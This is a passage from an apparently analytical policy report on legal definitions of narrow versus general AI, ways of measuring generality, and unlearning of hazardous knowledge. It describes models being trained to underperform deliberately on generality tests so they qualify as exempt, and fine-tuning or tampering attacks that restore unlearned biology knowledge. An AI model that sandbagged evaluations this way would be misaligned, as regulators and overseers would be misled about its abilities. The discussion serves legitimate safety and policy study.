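A court would probably choose the weakest of the three readings. The strictest would disqualify every product built on a general language model. Software with fully scripted replies already falls outside the definition of a chatbot, so the exemption would help hardly anyone, and American courts generally avoid readings that make a clause pointless. The exemption also refers to a "software application", which suggests that the product's filters count. On the weakest reading, "unable to" means little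 more than "limited to", so the law would in practice require only narrow behaviour, even though its wording seems to require narrow capability.

Regulations might not settle the question either. The Attorney General could write rules to carry out the bill's main duties, but could not impose any requirement that the bill doesn't expressly authorise, so a company could challenge a rule that made it test its product for off-topic answers. It is also unclear who would have to prove that a product is narrow. Because the exemption is part of the definition of a chatbot, the government may have to show that the software can respond outside its purpose, even though the company knows far more about the software.

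### State copies and the vagueness objection

Similar wording has spread to state bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the bills that existed in February by how they define chatbots. Bills in Iowa, Alabama, Oklahoma, Missouri and Virginia use definitions much like the GUARD Act's, and most of these bills exclude systems that give contextualised replies on narrow topics. Gluck and Fryc (2026) report that Oklahoma's SB 1521 has since become inactive.

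Other states have tried different approaches. Some bills, including Vermont's and Massachusetts's, cover anything that simulates conversation, which may include old customer-service menus with no AI in them. Bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona have long lists of exclusions, including one for narrow-topic tools. Utah's HB 286 and another Nebraska bill instead set a minimum number of users, which a regulator can check without deciding what a topic is. They cover human-like chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million users a month.

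New York's law defines a companion chatbot by what it does. The bot has to remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts customer service, research tools and internal business use. Gluck and Fryc (2026) report that Washington's governor has signed HB 2225, which their chart places in the same group. These laws are easier to apply because they don't require anyone to prove that a bot can't do something, but they leave the same doubt about whose use matters.

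McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their main products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of similar state bills in which an exemption for web applications could let Meta and Google escape rules meant for popular chatbots. An exemption for narrow software would attract the same kind of lobbying, and lobbyists could easily exploit the phrase "narrow specified purpose" because the company itself specifies the purpose.

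The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the original GUARD Act was too vague. The bill required age checks for every chatbot user and banned minors from any bot designed to "encourage or facilitate" emotional or interpersonal interaction. That description might cover a homework helper that says "good question" or a customer-service bot that apologises for a late parcel. EFF predicted that companies facing fines of up to $100,000 per violation would block teenagers or make their products worse for everybody rather than work out fine distinctions.

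The committee's rewrite partly resolves this. It requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions, and a bot is now a companion only if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways. The first is to present a lasting persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The second covers persistent signs of affection, but also "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A widow may tell the tax assistant that her husband died in March and ask how to file. If the assistant offers condolences before explaining the rules for joint returns, a cautious lawyer might worry that it now counts as a companion. The rewrite also raised the maximum penalty to $250,000, which gives companies more reason to be cautious.

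EFF's article doesn't discuss the exemption for narrow software, which partly answers its customer-service example. A shop's bot that could talk only about orders and returns would be exempt. But most bots that shops use run on general models, and the shops' lawyers can't be sure that a bot that usually declines other topics counts as "unable" to discuss them. The exemption helps EFF's case more than it hurts it, because a company can't rely on a safe harbour if it doesn't know how to prove that it qualifies.

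Legislators could make the wording less vague by naming a test and a pass mark. They would then have to choose the questions and say how hard the tester should try. The current wording leaves those choices to a court, which will make them after the product is on sale.

### Regulating the purpose instead

Wang and colleagues object to laws aimed at general models and would rather regulate applications. A hiring tool, a coding assistant and a generator of children's stories can all run on the same model, but their dangers are, respectively, discrimination, insecure software and unsuitable content. No single rule about the model addresses all three, so they argue that such laws tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

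Rules about technology can also lead people to look for ways round them. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and bred crops with the traits they wanted. Those crops may be no safer than the ones the law targeted. Companies could respond to a narrowness exemption in a similar way. If a topic filter is enough to qualify, they will add one, and the model underneath will be as general as before.

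The alternative is to regulate what a product is for. The AI Act already does this for the systems it calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. As Mayer Brown explains, Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. An inspector can read those documents, and the rules match the harm more closely because a hiring tool has to meet standards for hiring whatever model it runs on.

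An obvious weakness is that the provider writes the documents. The Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 partly addresses this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. The tax company would therefore be wise to state that its assistant explains tax returns and is not for assessing job applicants. That statement is easy to add, but it doesn't prevent an employer from pasting in CVs. The high-risk duties for such uses don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how regulators will treat a disclaimer that customers routinely ignore.

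The Digital Omnibus goes further for one kind of harm, banning AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it also bans systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A general image model can therefore break the rule even if its provider never intended it to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

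This is close to block-list narrowness, and an inspector can check for "reproducible" results because a second tester can repeat the first one's attempts. But a provider can comply by putting adequate safeguards around the model and leaving the ability in the weights, so the ban requires narrow behaviour on one subject, not narrow capability.

Wang and colleagues accept that rules about the technology itself are sometimes necessary, but only if rules about use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Help with biological weapons is a good candidate for such a rule, because making these weapons is already a crime, but punishing someone afterwards does little for the victims. A law that permitted only narrow models would be much harder to justify under the last condition, because it would remove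 useful abilities along with the dangerous ones.

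## Can generality be measured well enough to set a legal line?

A law that treats general and narrow models differently needs a way to tell them apart, but the AI Act has no scale for measuring "significant generality". Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They wrote it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the views are their own, and they leave regulators to decide what score is high enough. The Commission's guidelines rely on a computing threshold instead. Still, the framework shows in detail what a direct test of generality would involve and where it would go wrong.

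### From test questions to a score

The tester first specifies which model to test, which tools it can use, and what kinds of input it takes. The tester then classifies any model that can't accept instructions for varied tasks, such as a chess program, as narrow without testing it.

The tester then measures the remaining models in four domains. Burden and colleagues chose them from a list of 14 abilities that earlier researchers had adapted from theories of human intelligence:

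- Attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information.
- Comprehension and expression.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning.

The ten they left out include planning, memory and understanding other minds. They accept that someone else could defend a different selection.

The measurements come from ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Each rubric runs from level 0, meaning no demand, to level 5 and above. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated every question on every scale. A puzzle that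 asks where someone wrongly thinks a marble is might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the tester sorts the questions by level and discards any that make a higher demand on another scale. Otherwise a model might fail a logic question only because it didn't know the chemistry. The tester then plots the success rate at each level and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

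It answered 62% of those questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the tester repeated each of the hardest ones 500 times, the percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. This is an advantage in a legal test because a company couldn't improve its position by arguing for a different mix of easy and hard questions.

But an ability of 4 means only that the model gets half the level-4 questions right. The AI Act's definition requires a model to perform tasks "competently", and few employers would consider 50% accuracy competent for work such as preparing tax returns.

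The levels also don't yet correspond to anything outside the rubrics. Burden and colleagues suggest recalibrating them against people, so that about one person in ten could do a level-1 task and one in a thousand a level-3 task. Confirming a level-5 task directly would take about 100,000 volunteers, so they would extrapolate from easier questions. They would also have to choose whom to test, since scientists and the general public would produce different scales. Until somebody does this, a judge has no independent way to tell whether 4.0 is a reasonable standard of competence.

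The last step is to decide from the four domain scores whether the model counts as general. One option is to average the scores and compare the result with a threshold. The arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the scores' product) penalises weak domains more, and the harmonic mean (four divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals) penalises them most. The other option is to count the domains in which the model passes and require, say, three out of four.

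### Fifteen models and a line at 4.0

Burden and colleagues applied the averages to 15 language models. The models are now old and serve only to show how the method works. Nine appear below, with the result of setting the threshold at 4.0.

| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | General at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Undisclosed | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes |
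| OpenAI o1-mini | Undisclosed | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | Yes |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | Yes |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | No |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Undisclosed | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | No |
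| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | No |

At a threshold of 4.0, a 14-billion-parameter distilled model (one trained on the outputs of a larger model) counts as general-purpose, while GPT-4o and a Llama model 29 times the distilled model's size do not. This is a strange result for a test of whether a model can do many different things, because GPT-4o was the all-purpose model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024.

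Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 seems to capture the models that people "intuitively consider to be truly general-purpose", and they give GPT-4o as their example. But in their own table, GPT-4o scores below 4.0 under all three averages.

Lowering the threshold to 3.75 would include GPT-4o, but Llama 405B would still fall short by 0.02. Lowering it to 3.5 would include both Llama and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. A threshold that included Llama but excluded the smaller model would have to fall within the 0.05 gap between their scores. The table gives no margins of error, so it's impossible to tell whether a gap that small reflects a real difference.

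The odd ranking arises because the distilled models write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhou and colleagues found that writing out reasoning raises scores for logic and mathematics, whereas scores for knowledge mostly depend on a model's size, and none of the four domains is knowledge. Across all 16,108 questions, many of which do need knowledge, GPT-4o answered 71.3% correctly, the 14-billion-parameter model 69.8% and Llama 405B 68.3%. The choice of domains can therefore determine which of two similar models counts as general.

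A fixed threshold would also become outdated, because more models pass it every year. Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating it periodically. Raising it would make sense if the aim were to cover the leading models, but a model could then lose its general-purpose status without changing, only because its competitors had improved.

### When the formula decides

The choice of average hardly matters for these 15 models, because each is about equally good in every domain. The three means differ by less than 0.1 for most of the models, so Burden and colleagues suggest using the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

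All 15 are general language models, however, and a rule about narrowness has to work on models that aren't. Suppose a model scores 5 in two domains and 1 in the other two. Its arithmetic mean is 3.0, its geometric mean 2.24 and its harmonic mean 1.67. With a threshold of 2.5, the model is general-purpose by the arithmetic mean and narrow by the other two. With a threshold of 2.0, it is narrow only by the harmonic mean. A rule could instead count the domains in which a model passes. Under one such rule that Burden and colleagues mention, a model is general-purpose if it scores at least 4.0 in at least two domains, so this model would be general-purpose. If the rule required three domains, it would be narrow.

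A legislature would also have to specify how many scores go into the average. ADeLe has two scales for comprehension and expression and two for quantitative and logical reasoning, so the four domains contain six scales. If the invented model's two strong domains are the ones with two scales each, its arithmetic mean is 3.0 across the four domains but 3.67 across the six scales.

These choices could be reasonable policy. A regulator worried about broadly capable models might pick the harmonic mean, so that one serious gap is enough for a model to count as narrow. A regulator worried about companies creating such gaps on purpose might prefer the arithmetic mean. But the choice is political, and the legislature or the regulator would have to make it openly.

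### Breadth without strength

An average of abilities also conflates how capable a model is with how evenly its abilities are spread across domains. A model that scores 2 in every domain is perfectly even but falls far short of the threshold. A model that scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.0 despite a large gap in one domain.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues worked out a way to separate strength from breadth in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). (Two of them later co-wrote the Joint Research Centre framework, which doesn't use this measure.) In their account, a fully general agent can do every task up to some level of difficulty, while a specialist fails some easy tasks and succeeds at some hard ones.

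Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent gets right. Its capability Ψ is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

To measure how the successes are distributed, they weight each one by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

From these they calculate the spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), and define generality as 1/S.

Two models face tasks of difficulty 0 to 10. The first gets everything right up to difficulty 5 and nothing above it. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. The second gets everything right in half the test's subjects and nothing right in the others, so it gets half the tasks right at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, so an average score would rate the two models equally, but M is 25, the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, and generality is 0.2.

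Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that capability and generality can vary separately in practice. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between the two was only 0.03. In a test of completing series of letters, two simple programs did very well on capability but were less general than most of the humans, because they could solve some difficult series of one kind but not easy ones of another.

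This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general" than an average is, and it doesn't depend on how other models perform. It would still be difficult to put into a statute, because the result depends on which tasks are in the test and how the tester ranks their difficulty. A program that solved every letter series up to some difficulty would count as perfectly general on a test of only letter series. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, changing the definition of difficulty changed which program ranked as the most general.

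An assistant that could do a wide range of simple tasks but no hard ones would also get a very high generality score. That score is probably accurate, but few legislators want to restrict such a model. They would need a rule with separate thresholds for generality and capability.

### Do abilities rise together?

If models that are good at one thing were always good at everything else, a regulator could run a few tests and infer the rest. Considerable evidence suggests that models' abilities roughly follow this pattern.

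Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, when 96 model configurations had scores on all 12 of the benchmarks he studied. Each configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. One underlying component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which is only somewhat weaker.

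Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores correlate partly because models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall.

The pattern may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. A single component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later group had only four models, so this is at most a hint. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second component, only borderline significant, that distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but weak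 at vision and mathematics.

For ordinary commercial models, a moderately broad set of tests probably gives a good idea of overall ability. In Zhu's analysis, models' average scores on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in their scores on tests of professional and agentic work.

But these findings describe a population of models. Scores rise together partly because developers of general models mostly try to make them good at everything. If a developer deliberately removed one ability, or trained a model in only one subject, the usual correlations might not apply to that model. A narrow model is by definition unlike its competitors, and the less a model resembles them, the less a regulator can infer about abilities nobody tested.

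Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they used ADeLe's ratings to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged 0.84 for questions from familiar benchmarks and 0.75 for questions from entirely new ones. The predictions are useful, but a legal presumption about "a wide range of distinct tasks" would depend mainly on the score for new benchmarks.

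### Computing as a stand-in for generality

The existing rules avoid these problems by counting parameters or arithmetic operations. But in a study of more than 4,000 models on another public leaderboard, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) linked only about 40% of the variation in scores to model size. It also found that gains from scale on one benchmark could come with losses on another.

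The extreme cases in the Joint Research Centre table include Davinci-002, which has 175 billion parameters and a mean score of 0.90, and the distilled model, which has 14 billion parameters and a mean score of 4.13. The AI Act's one-billion-parameter rule of thumb would probably treat both as general, along with every other model in the table whose size is public. Within a model family, bigger models score higher, but Burden and colleagues observe that the gains become much smaller beyond a certain size.

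Distillation further weakens the proxy. The 14-billion-parameter model got much of its skill from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so a rule that counted only the operations used to train the small one would miss most of the computation behind it.

Zhu's results are consistent with this. Release date and scale together predicted 46% of the variation in the professional and agentic scores, while a model's other test results predicted 77%. Among the 58 configurations with known training compute, adjusting for both compute and date removed no more of the common factor than adjusting for date alone. He suggests this is because newer models tend to be larger.

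A regulator can reasonably use computing power to decide which models to look at first, but it is close to useless as evidence that a particular model is narrow.

### Tools and incentives to score low

A model's score also depends on which tools the tester allows. A calculator can make up for poor arithmetic, and a web search can supply facts that the model never learned. Burden and colleagues want regulators to specify the permitted tools in advance and give every model the same ones. This makes comparisons fair, but it doesn't settle which tools to allow. A model tested without any could qualify as narrow and then become general once a customer connects it to a search engine, while a test that allows many tools partly measures the tools.

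A definition based on what a model "can" do seems to favour a broad set that includes at least what customers can easily add. The AI Act's definition also points this way, since it covers models that developers can build into a variety of products.

Incentives are a bigger problem, because an exemption for narrow models would reward low scores. Companies normally want high scores, and benchmark designers have learned to watch for inflated ones. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that developers could exploit small changes near the threshold. If the average weights the four domains equally, the developer of the 14-billion-parameter model could bring its average below 4.0 by lowering its score in one domain by a little over half a level. The model would then be exempt while remaining nearly as useful.

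The developer could lower the model's scores without removing any abilities, by training it to underperform deliberately on tests. It could also fine-tune the model heavily on one subject so that its scores on others collapse, even if the lost abilities could be recovered, or publish the model before teaching it to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues report that Davinci-002 and a smaller model of the same kind, neither of which had this training, often repeated the question instead of answering it. This partly explains why they scored below 1. A customer who added the missing training would have a much more general model than the one the inspector tested.

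A regulator could give companies less reason to game the test by drawing two lines. Models scoring above the upper line would count as general, those below the lower line would count as provisionally narrow, and companies with models in between would have to produce more evidence. This would work reasonably well under the AI Act, where little depends on the classification. Under a law that permitted only narrow models, the regulator would also need to try hard to raise a low score before accepting it.

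### A low score and a dangerous ability

A regulator could learn very little about any one danger from a generality score, even an honest and accurate one. The four domains don't include knowledge of chemistry or biology, although ADeLe has a scale for the natural sciences. A developer could remove all information about nerve agents from a model without changing its score, and a model with a low score could contain a great deal of that information.

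Defining ability as a 50% success rate also works poorly for dangerous tasks. Suppose a model solves a difficult step in making a weapon one time in ten. That step is well beyond the model's measured ability, but a user who can recognise a correct answer can keep asking. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

The specialised models that worry biologists might never be tested. ADeLe's first version covers only text, and the framework excludes any model that can't take instructions for varied tasks. It would probably class a model that reads and writes only viral genomes as narrow before anyone had assessed what the model could design.

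## Can an ability be removed from a finished model?

A block-list rule, such as the Sanders-Casar plan for an agency that would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, assumes that developers can remove one ability from a model and leave the rest. Developers usually try to do this through unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Unlearning can sharply lower a model's scores on a forbidden subject, but in most published tests a little further training restores much of the knowledge, which suggests that unlearning had not removed it from the weights.

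### Matching a model that never learned

Unlearning first attracted interest because of privacy law. A company that deletes a person's records from its database, as that person may have a right to demand, may still have a model trained on them. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the classical definition. The developer divides the training data into a forget set to remove and a retain set containing everything else. Ideally, the altered model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, so the definition compares the range of models that each procedure could produce. Approximate unlearning allows the two ranges to differ by a stated amount.

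Retraining a large model without the forget set would meet this standard, but it usually costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper approximations.

Dangerous abilities don't fit the definition well, because no list of documents contains everything that taught a model virology. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers adapt the definition. The forget set becomes examples of the unwanted ability, and the retain set becomes examples of wanted ones. Neither has to come from the original training data. The ideal is still a model that never saw anything directly related to the ability, but such a model rarely exists outside small experiments, so researchers usually have nothing to compare the result with.

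### One method and its test

The best-known attempt is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which released a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from a model, known as unlearning. The published test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The test is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that leads to, borders on or forms part of dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. As a check, Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions. A model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

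The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token (a fragment of text) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that, at one chosen layer, hazardous text produces useless activations while ordinary text produces the same activations as before.

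The fine-tuning minimises a loss with two parts. The first part covers the hazardous text:

L_forget = average over hazardous tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

M_new(t) is the altered model's activations for token t, u is a random direction chosen once at the start, and c is a number that sets how large the activations should become. This part is small when hazardous text always produces roughly the same large, meaningless activations, which later layers struggle to process. The second part covers ordinary text:

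L_retain = average over ordinary tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_old(t) is the original model's activations, so any drift from them raises the loss. The total loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where a larger α better protects general ability but weakens the forgetting. Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They didn't try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

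On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues wanted to keep.

"The WMDP Benchmark", which introduced the unlearning method RMU, leaves later fine-tuning out of its threat model because a company with closed weights can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to users. The paper acknowledges that this does not prevent relearning in open models. RMU's design gives a reason to expect relearning there. The method changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and its loss rewards making knowledge unusable by later layers, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

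Newer methods have overtaken RMU, which now serves mostly as a baseline. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a method that lowers two small models' scores on hazardous knowledge more than RMU does and preserves slightly more general knowledge. The paper still uses WMDP to show this, but researchers have also built tests for other settings, such as *K-Bench* (2026) for models working as agents.

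### Hidden or erased?

A low score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer uses it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the difference with an example. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the fact is erased, the weights would be the same even if the right answer were 1949, so the weights and the answer share zero mutual information. If the fact is hidden, the weights still depend on the answer, and someone may be able to recover it.

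Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model's weights still contain information it was trained to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts chosen so that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. After applying an unlearning method to all of them, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. The retraining couldn't have taught the model those 157 facts, so any it recovered must still have been in the weights.

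Retraining recovered most of the facts that Deeb and Roger had tried to remove from Llama 3 8B. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, at settings that preserved most of the model's other knowledge. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Even when they made RMU much stronger, until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep had fallen to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

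The result was different for facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then had it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was under 35%, not far above guessing. Many unlearning studies use invented facts of this kind, such as the biographies of fictitious people in the popular benchmark TOFU. Success on them may be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge learned in pre-training, which is where a model would learn virology.

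Deeb and Roger also point out two limits of the test. A model could pass it without having lost any facts, if the unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't cover a skill such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with the rest. Its inability to cover skills is a serious gap for a regulator, because the Sanders-Casar list includes cyberattacks and deception, which are skills more than collections of facts.

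In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared more methods under more kinds of attack. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover it with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and a score for ordinary conversation, for the original model and four of the methods.

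| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Che and colleagues undid the leading methods for removing an ability with sixteen steps of fine-tuning. The only model on which this failed had been built to withstand later training, and it could barely produce fluent text. Because they fine-tuned on biology papers, they may have taught the models new material instead of recovering what had been removed. But a model can learn very little in sixteen steps, and Deeb and Roger got a similar result with an experiment designed to rule out new learning.

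The prompt attacks were much less effective. None raised any of the eight unlearned models above 39%, compared with 70% for the original. Unlearning may therefore be quite useful in a closed model that users can only prompt, but it is much less useful if the weights are public or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

### Newer relearning tests

Customers who fine-tune a model for innocent reasons might also restore what it had unlearned. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tested methods from RMU's family, a few examples related to the forgotten subject fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), however, models tended to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that didn't include it. The paper attributes this more to similar syntax than to similar subject matter. A developer that reports that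 ordinary fine-tuning is safe should therefore say which texts it tested.

Unlearning methods have improved. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to models that had initially forgotten equally well, and less came back with its own method than with the others. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports slower relearning than with older methods, though still faster than in a retrained model. The most encouraging result is in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which changes how the training algorithm computes each update to the weights. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten material, its best version stayed close to a reference model that had never been trained on any of it. That experiment tested whether a model could complete a memorised answer from its opening words, which is very different from helping somebody in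 a laboratory.

A high forgetting score doesn't guarantee that the forgetting will last. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability in one TOFU test, where the next-best method scored 0.83. Its forgetting also weakened when its developers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten biographies.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examined the models' internals instead. It applied 12 methods to models of up to 32 billion parameters and measured how much each method changed the model's sensitivity to different texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, three methods had almost no effect on this sensitivity. RMU changed it by about 7% for hazardous text and 6% for neighbouring science that the model was supposed to keep, a difference within the margin of error. For general text, the change was only 0.2%. RMU evidently separates biology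 from other text much better than it separates dangerous biology from the rest of the subject.

Relearning speed is an imperfect sign of whether knowledge was hidden. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a tiny model that receives a number x, either −1 or +1, and should return the same number. The model computes a·x with a set to 0, so it always answers 0 and contains no information about the right answer. One training step sets a to 1, which makes the model right every time.

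Rosati and colleagues scrubbed a task from a small language model and found that it took about 250 training steps to relearn the task, while a model that had never learned it needed only about 75. An inspector who judged by relearning speed alone would conclude that the scrubbed model knew less than the one that had never been taught. Rewriting one scrubbed model's weights in an equivalent form, which changed none of its answers, cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25. The researchers conclude that erasing information doesn't by itself guarantee that recovery will be slow, though they think unlearning can still be useful.

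### Copying the answers into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues show most clearly that two models can behave alike but differ internally, and they offer a way to exploit this. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by how closely it matched a model that had never learned Korean, the bilingual model had unlearned the language almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle did.

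They also used distillation, training a third model from random weights to imitate the oracle. It later learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The new model started with no Korean and imitated only outputs that showed none, so distillation could not pass the ability on. The bilingual model already had Korean in its weights, and imitating the oracle only taught it not to show the ability.

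In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had unlearned Korean by ordinary methods. The distilled copies resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they came from, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained without the data. The same held when the task was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. However, how well a copy does depends on the quality of its teacher. The unlearning method RMU gave a poor trade-off on arithmetic, and the copy distilled from the RMU model did less well.

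Distilling into a fresh network means training a model again. To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the network starts from scratch. More damage made the removed ability slower to relearn, but repairing the network took more computing. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, which helps because it is hard to sort trillions of words into safe and dangerous.

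These results come from models with about 100 million parameters. In a more realistic test, which tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the method still slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. These experiments don't show that the method works on a leading model.

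A company that already plans to distill a large model into a cheaper one could unlearn the ability first with little extra compute. Anyone else would need close to the compute of training a new model, and some proposed laws would restrict that. If this ratio held at larger scales, a developer that had used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model would need 6 to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to remove the ability. MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid a training run of that size.

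### What should "unlearning" mean?

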